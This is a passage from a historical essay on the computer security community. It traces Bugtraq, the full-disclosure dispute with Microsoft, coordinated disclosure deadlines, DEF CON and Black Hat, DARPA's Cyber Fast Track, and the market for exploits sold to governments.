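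Another reader, Dave Goldberg of the research organization MITRE, tested the claim and reported that he couldn't reproduce the flaw. On his system, logging wouldn't start if he pointed it at a file he didn't have permission to read. He wondered whether the vendor had fixed the problem, perhaps by accident. Shipley thought that was a good guess. He added that the bug wasn't new and that he had tested it on an older version at TRW, the defense contractor where he worked.

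A reader of this exchange could learn which systems were at risk and whether Shipley knew what he was talking about. Anyone could run the test, and if a poster's claim failed, others would point it out within a day. Hackers had always said that people should judge them by skill alone, but on their own bulletin boards it was mostly other hackers who judged them. The archive's index of the first 34 messages, Bugtraq (1993), includes a Sun Microsystems employee and Christopher Klaus, who founded the security company ISS the following year.

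Alfred Huger, who was writing a paper on Bugtraq's influence, pointed out that exploits had already circulated among subscribers to two earlier mailing lists, CORE and Zardoz. He thought Bugtraq's impact had been significant, both good and bad.

Bugtraq's welcome message to new subscribers (1995) invited detailed discussion of Unix security holes, including how to exploit and fix them. It also said the list was not about breaking into systems. Chasin could enforce that rule on posts, but not on what subscribers did with the information.

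In October 1994, Bugtraq's subscribers argued over whether someone should screen messages, after one complained of receiving what looked like credit card numbers. In *Re: Time for moderation?*, Andrew Hughes (1994) sided with those who feared censorship and said that anyone who wanted a moderated list was free to start one. Quentin Fennessy worried about delay, noting that a subscriber's valuable recent comments on a hole in the mail program Sendmail would have had to wait if a moderator had been on vacation.

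By May 1995 Bugtraq had 2,500 subscribers. In *From the moderator* (1995), Chasin announced that he had removed 43 of them in two days for abusing the list. He still welcomed exploit programs, along with patches, warnings and accounts of dealing with vendors. He began moderating the list on June 5 because of the "ridiculous amount of noise", as he put it in *MESSAGE FROM MODERATOR* (1995). Goerzen and Coleman found that the moderators later also kept out material such as stolen card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code.

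### The campaign against Microsoft

Bugtraq began as a list about Unix, but by the mid-1990s its subscribers were complaining more and more about Microsoft. In 1997 a consultant, Russ Cooper, started NTBugtraq, a separate list for flaws in Windows NT.

That March, free-software developer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, a program that let anyone with administrator access copy a Windows NT machine's hashed passwords. L0phtCrack could then guess the passwords. Microsoft replied that this was not a flaw and only showed how important it was to protect administrator accounts. The company was partly right, since an administrator of a Unix machine can also read the stored hashes. But Windows computed its hashes in a way that made them far easier to crack, and Microsoft was selling NT as the more secure system.

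The hackers' motives were mixed. In July 1997 the Los Angeles Times' *'Hacking Ain't What It Used to Be'* quoted an observer who thought they were protecting the public from Microsoft and other vendors. In Wired's *beyond hope hacks into big time*, Mudge of L0pht said that an exploit with an easy interface and a good name would get press, and "Microsoft hates that, and that's why we love it."

The same summer, a hacker called Hobbit listed problems in Microsoft's products at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Paul Leach, Microsoft's director of NT architecture, interrupted from the audience to say Hobbit had described an encryption mechanism wrongly. Hobbit asked him to wait for the question period. Leach interrupted again, and Hobbit skipped ahead in his talk.

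A few days later, Microsoft employees quietly took Hobbit, Mudge and a third critic, Yobie Benjamin, to dinner. A Microsoft marketing director told the trade press afterward that hackers "do a service" and that the company was listening. Benjamin called the dinner a good first effort. Mudge thought the employees had been forced to come, and said he nearly walked out after seven minutes. It isn't clear that the dinner changed Microsoft's products. Within a couple of weeks, L0pht was attacking the company on Bugtraq again.

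The Cult of the Dead Cow, a hacker group that shared some members with L0pht, pulled a much bigger stunt in August 1998, when it released Back Orifice at DEF CON, a hacker convention. According to The Outline, an online magazine, the name was a pun on Microsoft's BackOffice, and the program gave its user remote access to computers running Windows 95 or 98. One part ran hidden on the target computer, and the other let someone elsewhere read that computer's files, record what its owner typed and run commands.

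Microsoft correctly answered that Back Orifice used no vulnerability, because it worked only after someone had installed it, usually by tricking the owner. The hackers objected to the design of Windows 95 and 98, which placed no limits on what a running program could do. They also pointed out that Microsoft sold its own remote administration software, which The Outline describes as functionally no different from many hacking tools. But Back Orifice hid itself from the person at the keyboard, which is more useful to an intruder than to an administrator.

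### Culp's case against "information anarchy"

In the year before October 2001, the worms Ramen, Lion, Sadmind, Code Red and Nimda spread across the internet. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, believed that security researchers had helped to build them. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he asked researchers to stop publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. He still wanted them to find and report flaws and, once a fix was ready, to publish which products were affected, what an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves. Culp told CNET that he wanted self-restraint, not new laws (Lemos, 2001, *Security woes*).

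He started from the claim that complex software will always have flaws, so it matters how people handle them. Schneier and the open-source advocate Eric Raymond agreed that flaws were inevitable, but in *If you can't stand the heat*, Raymond (2001) blamed Microsoft's "negligent engineering" for the epidemics. Apache, an open-source program, ran two thirds of the world's web servers, he wrote, yet intruders kept breaking into Microsoft's less common IIS. His comparison of web servers was reasonable, but his account of the worms was poor. He listed Lion among Microsoft's failures, though it infected Linux machines. Ramen also infected Linux machines, and Sadmind spread through Sun's Solaris.

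Culp's main evidence was that all five worms used flaws for which someone had published exploit instructions. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. This is good evidence that the worm writers copied, but it doesn't establish that they would have failed without the instructions. Culp told Lemos that limiting disclosure was "not a panacea" and that he expected fewer attacks, not none. The critic Jericho (2001), in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue*, argued that an exploit had usually passed from its author to friends, and from them to a wide circle of hackers, before it appeared on Bugtraq, but he gave no figures. If he was right, keeping exploits off Bugtraq would have kept them from novices and administrators but not from well-connected attackers.

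Culp compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded movie house. Schneier replied that there actually was a fire, since the flaw existed whether or not anyone mentioned it. His reply is a fair defense of people who report flaws, but Culp objected only to publishing instructions for exploiting them.

Administrators, Culp continued, don't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, just as nobody needs to know how to cause a headache to take an aspirin. The comparison works if a patch exists and does no harm. Richard Forno, a security executive writing in The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability*, quoted Jericho's list of the options a vague CERT advisory left administrators. They could make drastic changes to their networks, wait weeks for a patch, or search tens of thousands of lines of code for the problem, and they had no facts to persuade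 a manager to accept the downtime. Forno added that many administrators had used technical details published by the company eEye to watch for Code Red. Schneier also wanted demonstration code because it was the only way to check that a patch worked. Microsoft had recently spent ten weeks on a patch that then crashed some machines.

Culp also argued that publishing flaws hadn't scared users into protecting themselves. Patches had been available before the worms appeared, in some cases for a year, but few people had installed them. McClure and Scambray (2000) had claimed the opposite a year earlier in *Anti-hacking method of full disclosure under attack*. In their experience, an administrator who showed a manager the manager's own cracked password was much more likely to get money for security. Both claims could be true, because people who heeded a warning would not have been among the worms'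 victims.

The patches also weakened Culp's case because critics of full disclosure usually worried about researchers who published before the vendor had a fix, and these worms attacked flaws that already had one. Microsoft soon proposed that researchers withhold the details for 30 days after a patch. If a patch was already a year old when the worm appeared, the 30 days would have ended eleven months earlier.

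Culp also warned that if openness about flaws led to attacks, vendors would have "no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers". Schneier took this as a threat, and as proof that only publicity would make Microsoft act. Jericho gave the example of Passport, Microsoft's login service. When the researcher Marc Slemko published a way to steal data from it, Microsoft dealt with the problem in two days. It is unfair to compare this with the ten-week patch, because Microsoft ran Passport on its own servers and could switch it off, whereas a Windows patch has to work on millions of other people's computers.

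Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their language suggested. Schneier thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute point-and-click attack tools. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice, and he was tired of companies that publicized flaws to sell their own services. But he would not give up demonstration code, because without it a vendor could dismiss a flaw as theoretical. He admitted that demonstrations and attack tools sometimes differed only in how they were marketed.

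### Deadlines

The compromise was coordinated disclosure, earlier called responsible disclosure. The finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Jericho pointed out that hackers had written rules for this before Culp's essay. In June 2000 a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy released RFPolicy, a set of such rules, because vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance to respond. He said he would follow it himself and that others could use or change it.

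Microsoft announced its own plan in November 2001, with the security companies @stake, BindView, Foundstone, Guardent and ISS. Members would keep details of flaws from the public during a grace period, but could share them with law enforcement. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called the arrangement an "Information Cartel". Jericho suspected that Microsoft had rewarded or pressured the companies to join, but his evidence was one unnamed engineer and his own guesswork. His point about Chris Wysopal, L0pht's Weld Pond, was better supported. Rain Forest Puppy had thanked Wysopal for helping with RFPolicy, but Wysopal, by then at @stake, was speaking for Microsoft's version.

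In February 2002 Wysopal and Steve Christey of MITRE submitted draft rules to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Some members objected that the task force shouldn't regulate people's conduct, and the two withdrew the draft. An archive at the University of Fribourg identifies Microsoft's coalition as the Organization for Internet Safety, which issued its own guidelines in 2003.

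| Rules | Time for the vendor | Details after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy 2.0 (2000) | 5 working days to reply, then as long as the vendor keeps the finder informed | No required delay |
| CERT (by 2001) | 45 days | No required delay |
| Christey and Wysopal draft (2002) | 7 days to reply, about 30 to fix | A grace period for users |
| Organization for Internet Safety (2003) | 7 days to reply, about 30 to fix | Held back for 30 days |
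| Google Project Zero (current) | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Held back for 30 days |

All these rules depended on someone at the vendor reading the report. According to a passage in the Fribourg archive, most vendors in 2002 had no process for handling reports, or even an email address for them. Some hackers didn't want to wait anyway. In July 2002 the founders of Full Disclosure, a new unmoderated mailing list, announced it in *New security mailing list.. full-disclosure* (2002) and complained that Bugtraq had changed for the worse.

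Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, made the fixed deadline famous. It started in 2014, and it publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor is ready, with a short extension if a fix is about to appear. In July 2025 it began a trial rule under which, within a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. The rule is meant to help companies that build other firms' code into their products. These companies may not know a fix is coming, and their customers stay exposed until they ship it.

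Bugtraq went quiet in 2021. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* attributes its slow decline to bug bounties and other social changes. In August 2026 the researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched it at DEF CON, promising "no corporate filter". His press release, Bugtraq (2026), asked for volunteers to moderate the list.

### A toy model

Schneier compared these policies by imagining a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises as more people learn about the flaw, jumps when someone writes an easy exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. He called the area under the curve the "window of exposure" and thought any policy should aim to make it as small as possible.

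Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw does 1 unit of harm a month if attackers secretly know about it, and 10 units a month if it is public and unfixed. Let *p* be the chance that attackers already know about it. The vendor takes 24 months to write a fix if the flaw is kept secret, three months if it is reported privately with a deadline, and one month if it is published immediately.

| Policy | Expected harm | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
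|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 24*p* | 12 | 4.8 |
| Immediate publication | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deadline | 3*p* | 1.5 | 0.6 |

If there is an even chance that attackers already know about the flaw, publication does slightly less harm than secrecy. If the chance is one in five, publication does about twice as much harm as secrecy. The two policies do equal harm when *p* is 10/24, or about 0.42. Much of the quarrel between Microsoft and the hackers was therefore about how often attackers already knew about the flaws researchers found, which nobody knew.

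The deadline does best at every value of *p*, but only because the model assumes that vendors always meet it. If a fraction *q* of vendors instead miss it and need one more month, with the flaw now public, the expected harm rises by 10*q*. At *p* = 0.2, the deadline would still be better than secrecy unless more than 42 percent of vendors were late.

The model's largest omission is users who never patch. It excludes harm after the fix is released, which is when the worms of 2001 did all their damage. It also doesn't account for how publication lets administrators protect themselves before a patch exists and teaches vendors to write better software. And it holds *p* constant, though attackers have more time to find a flaw that stays secret for two years.

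### What researchers measured

Hackers were right that publishing flaws makes vendors work faster, though it probably has less effect than they claimed. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) used records from CERT and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once the flaw was public. Vendors were slower when someone other than CERT disclosed the flaw. The study was observational, and finders may have published some flaws because a patch was close, which would inflate the estimate.

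In the toy model, publication cuts the wait from 24 months to one. With the study's figure and a constant chance of a patch over time, publication would cut the wait only to about ten months and lead to 96 units of harm instead of 10. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the study's average includes vendors who were already working on a fix, while the model's vendor ignores the flaw until someone publishes it. Still, a hacker who published in 1997 could not count on a patch within weeks.

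Culp was right that attacks increase after publication. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched data that Symantec's security software had collected from 11 million Windows computers for malicious files known to exploit particular flaws, and checked whether the files had appeared before the flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. The early attacks on 11 of these were previously unknown. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

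Both sides can use these results. Attackers sometimes do hold a flaw for most of a year without their victims knowing, as Schneier said. But the increase in attacks afterward can be far greater than the tenfold rise in the toy model. Attack counts don't directly measure harm, though, because secret attacks tend to hit a few chosen targets, while later ones often hit machines that their owners have already patched. The method also misses any secret attack whose files Symantec never identified.

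The value of *p* is harder to find, since attackers don't publish lists of what they have. The RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) draws on a private group's records of more than 200 exploits for flaws that were unknown to vendors when the group acquired them. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone made its flaw public. These figures count only public discoveries, so they leave out cases where a rival group found the same flaw and kept it secret.

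*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rate. Of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, between 15 and 20 percent were independently found again within a year. Many people search that kind of software for flaws, which probably explains part of the difference.

Neither study measured *p* directly, because a second finder may be another honest researcher. But if *p* for an ordinary flaw is close to these rates, immediate publication does more harm in the toy model than secrecy. Schneier helped produce one of these figures, which weaken the case he made in 2001. The figures don't apply to a flaw that attackers are known to be using. In that case *p* is 1, and secrecy does 24 units of harm. Even immediate publication does much less, which is why Project Zero allows only seven days for such flaws.

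Deadlines have a good record, though nobody has tested them against a control group. Ryan Schoen of Google's Project Zero reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws, or 93 percent, that the team sent them under its 90-day rule between 2019 and 2021. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly three years. Google chooses what to examine, and a vendor may hurry more for Google than for an unknown hacker, so others can't expect the same results. But the share of vendors that were late was far below the 42 percent at which the deadline would lose its advantage.

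Keeping exploits secret after a patch, as Culp wanted, has proved harder. In 2003, Polish researchers found a serious flaw in Windows and withheld their exploit. Chinese researchers compared Microsoft's patch with the old code, worked out the attack and published it, and within weeks someone had built the Blaster worm to use the same flaw. Slammer, a worm that shut down parts of the internet in January 2003, better supports Culp's argument. Its author borrowed from demonstration code that the researcher David Litchfield had shown at Black Hat the previous summer. When the worm struck, Microsoft's patch was six months old, and tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it.

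### Why Microsoft changed

On January 15, 2002, three months after Culp's essay, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. He told them to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The Windows division stopped work on new features for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched their old code for flaws.

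The timing of the change suggests that the worms were a bigger cause than public criticism. Goerzen and Coleman attribute the change to years of that criticism, which damaged Microsoft's reputation until the company had to respond. But hackers had been publishing flaws in Windows NT for about five years, and Microsoft had set up a response center, issued bulletins and talked to its critics without changing how it wrote software. Nimda struck in September 2001, and within weeks Microsoft had announced a program to make its products more secure and the research firm Gartner had advised businesses to abandon IIS. In his memo, Gates mentioned the September 11 attacks and that year's highly publicized computer viruses. Timberg reported that Microsoft acted because large customers were threatening to leave.

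Disclosure still helped bring about Microsoft's reform. Critics had spent years telling the company's customers that its products were unsafe, so when the worms arrived, the customers already had an explanation and knew whom to blame. If Culp was right that the worms' writers relied on published exploits, disclosure also contributed to the reform by making the worms easier to write.

The worms gave Microsoft a reason to hire security experts, but they don't explain why it recruited hackers. Window Snyder, one of the recruits, came from Boston's hacker scene and had worked at @stake. At Microsoft she hosted BlueHat, a conference that brought hackers in to meet the company's engineers. A member of L0pht described the new policy as "If you can't beat them, hire them." Disclosure probably influenced this policy more than it had influenced the memo, because Microsoft's engineers had been reading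 these hackers' work, and arguing with it, since at least 1997.

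## DEF CON, Black Hat and government recruitment

Employers could judge hackers' work on Bugtraq, but many who posted there used handles and had never held a job in security. Employers and hackers met in person at conventions in Las Vegas. Jeff Moss, a hacker who called himself the Dark Tangent, started DEF CON there in 1993 as a party. In 1997 he added Black Hat, which sold companies much of the same knowledge at corporate prices. Government agents came to DEF CON from the first year, and by 2011 a Pentagon official was offering research contracts on stage at Black Hat.

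### One party and two businesses

In the late 1980s Moss ran 11 bulletin boards from a spare room in California. In The Record's 2025 interview *Jeff Moss on DEF CON and its shadow power*, he recalled deleting irrelevant messages so strictly that people were eager to join. When a friend from one of his networks was moving away, Moss offered to organize a farewell party in Las Vegas. The friend left early, so Moss held the party for everyone else. He had also faxed an invitation to the local Secret Service office.

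About 100 people came to the first DEF CON at the Sands Hotel. Admission cost $30, according to InfoconDB's online index entry *DEF CON 1 (1993)*, which dates the event to June. July is more likely, because Cringely (1993), in *DoubleSpace may not scan your hardware, but DEF CON denizens do*, wrote in InfoWorld on July 19 that it had taken place the week before. He put the hackers' median age at 17 and reported that hotel security had temporarily shut the convention down because people were sleeping in the meeting room. The story has changed with retelling, and Colston (2026), in the trade-press article *DEF CON*, says the convention started with 30 people in a hot tub.

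Moss had not planned a second party, but the guests wanted one, and attendance roughly doubled in 1994. By the third year some visitors were wrecking equipment that he had to pay for, and regulars appointed themselves to keep order. Moss says companies had also begun offering hackers jobs, because banks were going online and needed help. Some hackers spent the new money on champagne and limousines, while others cared only about the technology. Moss started Black Hat for the professional side. He says DEF CON was there to "keep DEF CON weird" and Black Hat to "help get me a better job".

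The first Black Hat took place just before DEF CON in July 1997. A Microsoft architect interrupted Hobbit's talk there. The organizers promised to put companies' engineers and programmers face to face with hackers. They partnered with Cambridge Technology Partners, the consulting company whose voicemail L0pht later used against it.

Moss kept DEF CON but sold Black Hat in 2005 to CMP Media, part of the British publisher United Business Media. Informa, a larger events company, bought the publisher in 2018 and moved Black Hat into a division called Informa Festivals in 2025. Black Hat listed Cisco, which had tried to stop a talk there in 2005, among its top sponsors for 2026.

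| Year | DEF CON attendance | DEF CON ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | about 100 | $30 |
| 2019 | about 30,000 | $300 cash |
| 2022 | about 25,000 | $360 cash |
| 2024 | about 27,300 | $480 online |
| 2025 | about 26,000 | $540 online |
| 2026 | not available | $520 cash, $560 online |

The 2019 and 2022 prices come from two Black Hat pages, *Register Now* and *DEF CON Registration*, for visitors who were going on to DEF CON. The online prices come from DEF CON's shop. A forum moderator, sleestak, announced the 2026 cash price in *DEF CON 34 Early Bird Pricing Ends*.

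DEF CON's original $30 would be about $70 in today's money. Much of the increase is recent, since the cash price rose 73 percent between 2019 and 2026. Black Hat's early price for its two days of talks rose more slowly, from $2,195 in 2018 to $2,699 in 2025, but was still five times the price of DEF CON. LastPass' *Your complete guide to Black Hat USA 2026* puts the latest price above $2,700, with training courses extra. The nonprofit BSides Las Vegas, held the same week, charged $110 in 2026 and let volunteers in free, according to BSidesLV's *Registration Information*.

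### Talks and contests as job trials

Moss said that when he started DEF CON, "there were no real jobs for people our age in computer security". Grier (2009), who teaches technology policy, quoted him in *Honor Among Thieves* and added that the recession of 1990 and 1991 had left many young programmers looking for work. Grier also thought that much of the information hackers shared in those years was false, and that an organization was needed to sort it.

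Conventions helped employers judge hackers' skill. A speaker had to explain a flaw to an audience that included people able to spot a mistake, and sometimes the engineers who had built the product. Bugtraq's readers could test a claim too, but they couldn't see how its author handled hostile questions. Employers learned less about a hacker's discretion from a talk, because speakers chose their own subjects, while a consultant who finds a client's flaws usually has to keep them private.

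DEF CON's best-known contest, capture the flag, began in 1996 with a few servers for people to attack and judges who awarded points. In the later form, each team runs its own copy of the same programs, in which the organizers have hidden vulnerabilities. A team has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it to steal a secret piece of data, the flag, from its rivals. Meanwhile, it must fix its own copy without breaking the program. By 2003 so many people wanted to play that the organizers added a qualifying round.

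Companies could also use the contest to prove themselves. In 2002 the makers of Immunix, a hardened version of Linux, entered a team to measure how well it withstood attack. They taunted rival teams and gave them access to their servers. The team came second, and nobody broke into the services it ran on Immunix. But the contest didn't show whether a player would respect a client's limits. In 2008 one team exploited a bug in the game itself and built such a large lead that it spent most of the contest playing Guitar Hero.

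Recruiters watched all this without announcing themselves. Moss remembers asking a man at the edge of the room what he was doing there. The man said he was from the Defense Intelligence Agency and was looking for other people who were watching, to find out whether anyone else had come to recruit hackers. By 2011, agencies were recruiting openly. *Darpa's New 'Fast Track' Okays Hacker Projects in Just Seven Days* (Lim, 2011) describes their recruiting booths at Black Hat and federal employees partying with hackers at DEF CON.

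No one knows how many jobs came out of this. The accounts are anecdotes, often from people whose careers went well. Jason Haddix, a penetration tester interviewed in HackerOne's *Hacker AFK*, gives the conventions less credit. He thinks L0pht and other small consultancies led the way by showing that hackers could work legally, and that DEF CON became "a touch softer" as a result. He started in the 2000s, so he didn't see the change begin, and he places Black Hat after those consultancies, though it came before @stake. The consultancies and conventions probably influenced each other, because the conventions gave consultancies a place to find staff and hackers a place to become known.

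### Federal agents in the audience

A prosecutor from Operation Sun Devil spoke at the first DEF CON, and several of the hackers were shaken to find her sitting at the back. Cringely reported that she told them, "Just don't commit any felonies in front of me." Moss remembers a prosecutor, perhaps the same woman, walking past hackers who were emptying bags of telephone company documents onto the ballroom floor. She asked whether the dumpster the documents came from had been inside or outside the fence. They said outside, and she told them to enjoy themselves.

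The organizers made the agents' presence into a game called "Spot the Fed". Anyone who suspected a person of working for the government could point them out to the crowd. If the suspect admitted it, the accuser won a shirt reading "I spotted the fed" and the agent got one reading "I am the fed". The game let identified agents stay and meet hackers on friendlier terms than in a raid.

Moss joined the Department of Homeland Security's advisory council in June 2009. Three years later General Keith Alexander, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), gave the keynote at the 20th DEF CON. Moss, who asked the first question, wanted to know whether the NSA really kept a file on everyone. Alexander said the agency's job was foreign intelligence, and he called the idea that it had millions of dossiers on people "absolute nonsense".

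In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden quoted that speech when he questioned James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, who denied any deliberate surveillance of Americans on that scale. In June, documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed that the agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. On July 11 Moss published a statement titled "Feds, We Need Some Time Apart", asking federal employees not to attend DEF CON that year. The convention had never made such a request before, and it couldn't enforce this one because it sold badges for cash and didn't ask for names.

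Black Hat, by contrast, had Alexander give its opening keynote on July 31, the day before DEF CON began, and some of the audience heckled him. Moss had founded both conventions, but by then Black Hat belonged to a publisher whose customers included government agencies.

The break was short. In 2024 Moss appeared on stage at DEF CON with Jen Easterly, who directed CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity. University of South Florida's *Dr. Scuba attends DEF CON, the world's largest hacker conference* reports that they suggested replacing the word "vulnerability" with "product defect", to make it easier to hold manufacturers accountable. L0pht had asked the Senate for legal liability in 1998. Easterly was making a similar case to hackers, though she proposed a change of vocabulary and not a law. Whittaker (2026), in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas*,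 picked out a 2026 talk by Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department prosecutor, on mending relations between the department and security researchers.

### Cyber Fast Track

By August 2011, Mudge of L0pht was working at DARPA under his real name, Peiter Zatko. That month he used a keynote at Black Hat to promote Cyber Fast Track, which paid small groups of hackers for short research projects.

They had rarely been able to get such money before. Zatko told Communications of the ACM that federal agencies were set up for "multi-million dollar, multi-year-long efforts". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Hat 2011* (2011), he complained that it often took a team to write a proposal and about eight months to get the money. Many federal research contracts also repay a company's costs as they arise. To win one, a company needs an accounting system that satisfies government auditors, which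 two friends with day jobs are unlikely to have.

Zatko also thought large projects were poorly suited to countering attackers. By his count, a typical defensive software suite in 2005 had 10 million lines of code, while the average piece of malicious software had 125. The comparison supports his view that a few people can do useful security research cheaply, though it is a little unfair because the suite has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one to work.

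DARPA didn't need to change the law to speed things up. The rules in DARPA's *Research Announcement Cyber Fast Track (CFT)* (2011) worked around the obstacles in this way:

1. An applicant sent a proposal of no more than 16 pages, not counting figures and appendices, for work lasting under a year. DARPA preferred projects of two to four months.
2. The applicant named a fixed price. Hourly rates needed justification, but the going commercial rate for similar talent would do in place of rates approved by government auditors.
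3. DARPA chose the projects, and one established company, which already had a federal contract, hired each winner as a subcontractor. This took about ten working days.
4. The winner received money only on delivering something, such as a report or a piece of code. Anyone who wanted pay every two weeks had to plan a delivery every two weeks.

Winners kept commercial rights to their work, and the government could use it for its own purposes. Applicants had to list the tools they had released and the talks they had given at hacker conferences, so the Pentagon now treated those talks as credentials. They also had to explain how they would defeat their own invention, and DARPA told them it was fine to identify weaknesses but "not acceptable to believe that there are none".

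GovLoop's *DARPA's Cyber Fast Track adds agility to research funding* reported that the program's first seven contracts took an average of seven days to approve, with a median of four. Raphael Mudge, an independent developer who won a contract, explained on his blog that he wasn't the Mudge who ran the program. He called the contract a milestone in his career and answered questions he expected other hackers to have about applying.

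According to DARPA's *Cyber Fast Track (CFT)*, the program received 550 proposals and awarded 135 contracts between August 2011 and April 2013, or about one contract for every four proposals. Ninety percent of the proposals came from people or companies that had never worked with the government. This is good evidence that procedure, more than dislike of the Pentagon, had kept many of them away. But DARPA didn't report what share of the contracts went to these newcomers, and the winners included the University of Tulsa and some established research companies.

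DARPA's summary did not give the program's total cost. Route Fifty's *DOD is looking to fund a few good hackers* (2011) reported that Zatko expected to fund 20 to 100 projects a year at "considerably under $1 million", presumably each. If every project stayed under that limit, the program cost well under $135 million.

Some of the money went to well-known hackers. Dan Farmer, whose employer had fired him in 1995 over a free program that scanned networks for flaws, won contracts for two projects, one on weaknesses in the systems used to manage servers remotely. Great Scott Gadgets developed HackRF, a cheap, open-source radio that can imitate almost any wireless device. Charlie Miller studied the chips that let phones make contactless payments, and later the computers in cars.

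### Selling exploits to governments

In its announcement, DARPA described the program's field as "computer and network operations", a military term that covers both attack and defense. Most of the projects were defensive, but Pwnie Express built a power strip for penetration tests that secretly connected to the network of whoever plugged it in. Digital Operatives designed a storage drive that could alter data on its way to the computer.

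Other contractors sold exploits outright. Dave Aitel, who had worked at the NSA and then at @stake, founded Immunity in 2002 to sell a library of exploits to penetration testers. Its federal branch later won a Cyber Fast Track contract to look for exploitable flaws in Windows drivers. Miller, also a former NSA employee, disclosed in 2007 that he had sold an exploit for a Linux program to a US government agency for $50,000. The French company Vupen sold governments subscriptions to its exploits, and the NSA bought one in 2012. That year Vupen's hackers broke into Google's Chrome browser at a contest and refused to tell Google exactly how, because they wanted to keep the technique for their customers.

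Sellers argue that they help defend their countries. They say police and intelligence agencies have to get into some people's devices, and that an exploit aimed at one suspect's phone is less dangerous than a law requiring every manufacturer to build in a way around its encryption. Critics reply that an exploit keeps its value only while the manufacturer doesn't know about the flaw, so everyone else who owns the same phone stays exposed, including the buyer's own citizens. The customers also aren't always democracies. Files leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, showed that Sudan had been a client.

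The RAND study of a private exploit collection partly supports the sellers. Outsiders rarely found and disclosed the same flaws, so a government that keeps a flaw secret will often be alone, or nearly alone, in knowing about it. But an enemy can also steal an exploit. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits taken from the NSA, and a month later the WannaCry worm used one of them to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before the worm. In 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at Trenchant, the exploit business of the American defense contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling its secrets to a Russian broker.

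Exploit sales can reasonably count as national defense, but they are harder to describe as computer security because the customer is paying to take control of a computer away from its owner. Selling exploits was the most direct way for hackers to earn money from the skills of the underground, though they got no public credit for it. They couldn't give a talk about the work, post it to Bugtraq or show it to their next employer.

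Working on the same side as the government didn't protect hackers from prosecution either. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, had stopped WannaCry from spreading. In August 2017, FBI agents arrested him at the Las Vegas airport on his way home from DEF CON. The charges concerned banking malware he had helped write before he became well known.

### Engineers, officials and women

Haddix remembers a DEF CON at which almost everyone was "sort of a black hat". In his account, this changed when attacks on websites became important. Web developers already understood the code, so they could move into security without having broken into anything. A web developer in 2010 could attend DEF CON if an employer paid for the ticket, whereas L0pht's members had needed an invitation to join the best bulletin boards.

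Officials came to speak as well as to recruit. Grier's former student, an Army officer in an elite cybersecurity unit whom he calls Major X, gave a DEF CON talk called "A Hacker's Guide to Government Cybersecurity Strategies". The organizers knew she was in the military. She told Grier she hadn't learned much, because her unit already knew most of what the speakers discussed, but she had met interesting people. She gathered that most of them did security for large companies, though they used only handles and avoided talking about work. Grier looked through a couple of hundred photographs without finding her and had to rely on her account for the rest.

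Her story shows that a woman in uniform could get onto the stage by 2009. But she was already an expert, so it is little evidence of how welcome a beginner would have been. Grier found that the convention still ranked people, with different badges for speakers, press and organizers, and slang that excluded outsiders. Visitors who failed to protect their computers could have their names displayed on a screen called the Wall of Sheep.

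Nobody has reliable figures on how many women attended in those years, partly because attendees paid cash and gave no names, which also protected hackers and agents. Surveys of the wider security workforce are more reliable but hard to compare over time. ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, found in 2017 that women made up 11 percent of the profession. Its next figure was 24 percent, but by then it also counted other IT staff who spent at least a quarter of their time on security, so much of the apparent increase came from the new definition.

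## Hackers and engineers who opposed the new industry

Many hackers disliked what the jobs and contracts were doing to the underground. In 2000, the year L0pht joined @stake, the magazine 2600 held a conference panel called "Selling Out: The Pros and Cons of Working for The Man". Some security engineers also objected to hiring hackers because they thought it rewarded people for breaking into computers.

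### Gweeds's talk

On July 14, 2002, a hacker called Gweeds spoke at H2K2, a conference run by 2600. In his abstract for the talk, *Black Hat Bloc or How I Stopped Worrying About Corporations* (2002), he complained that people were using Bugtraq posts as résumés. Greene (2002) covered the talk for The Register in *Security industry's hacker-pimping slammed* and openly approved of it.

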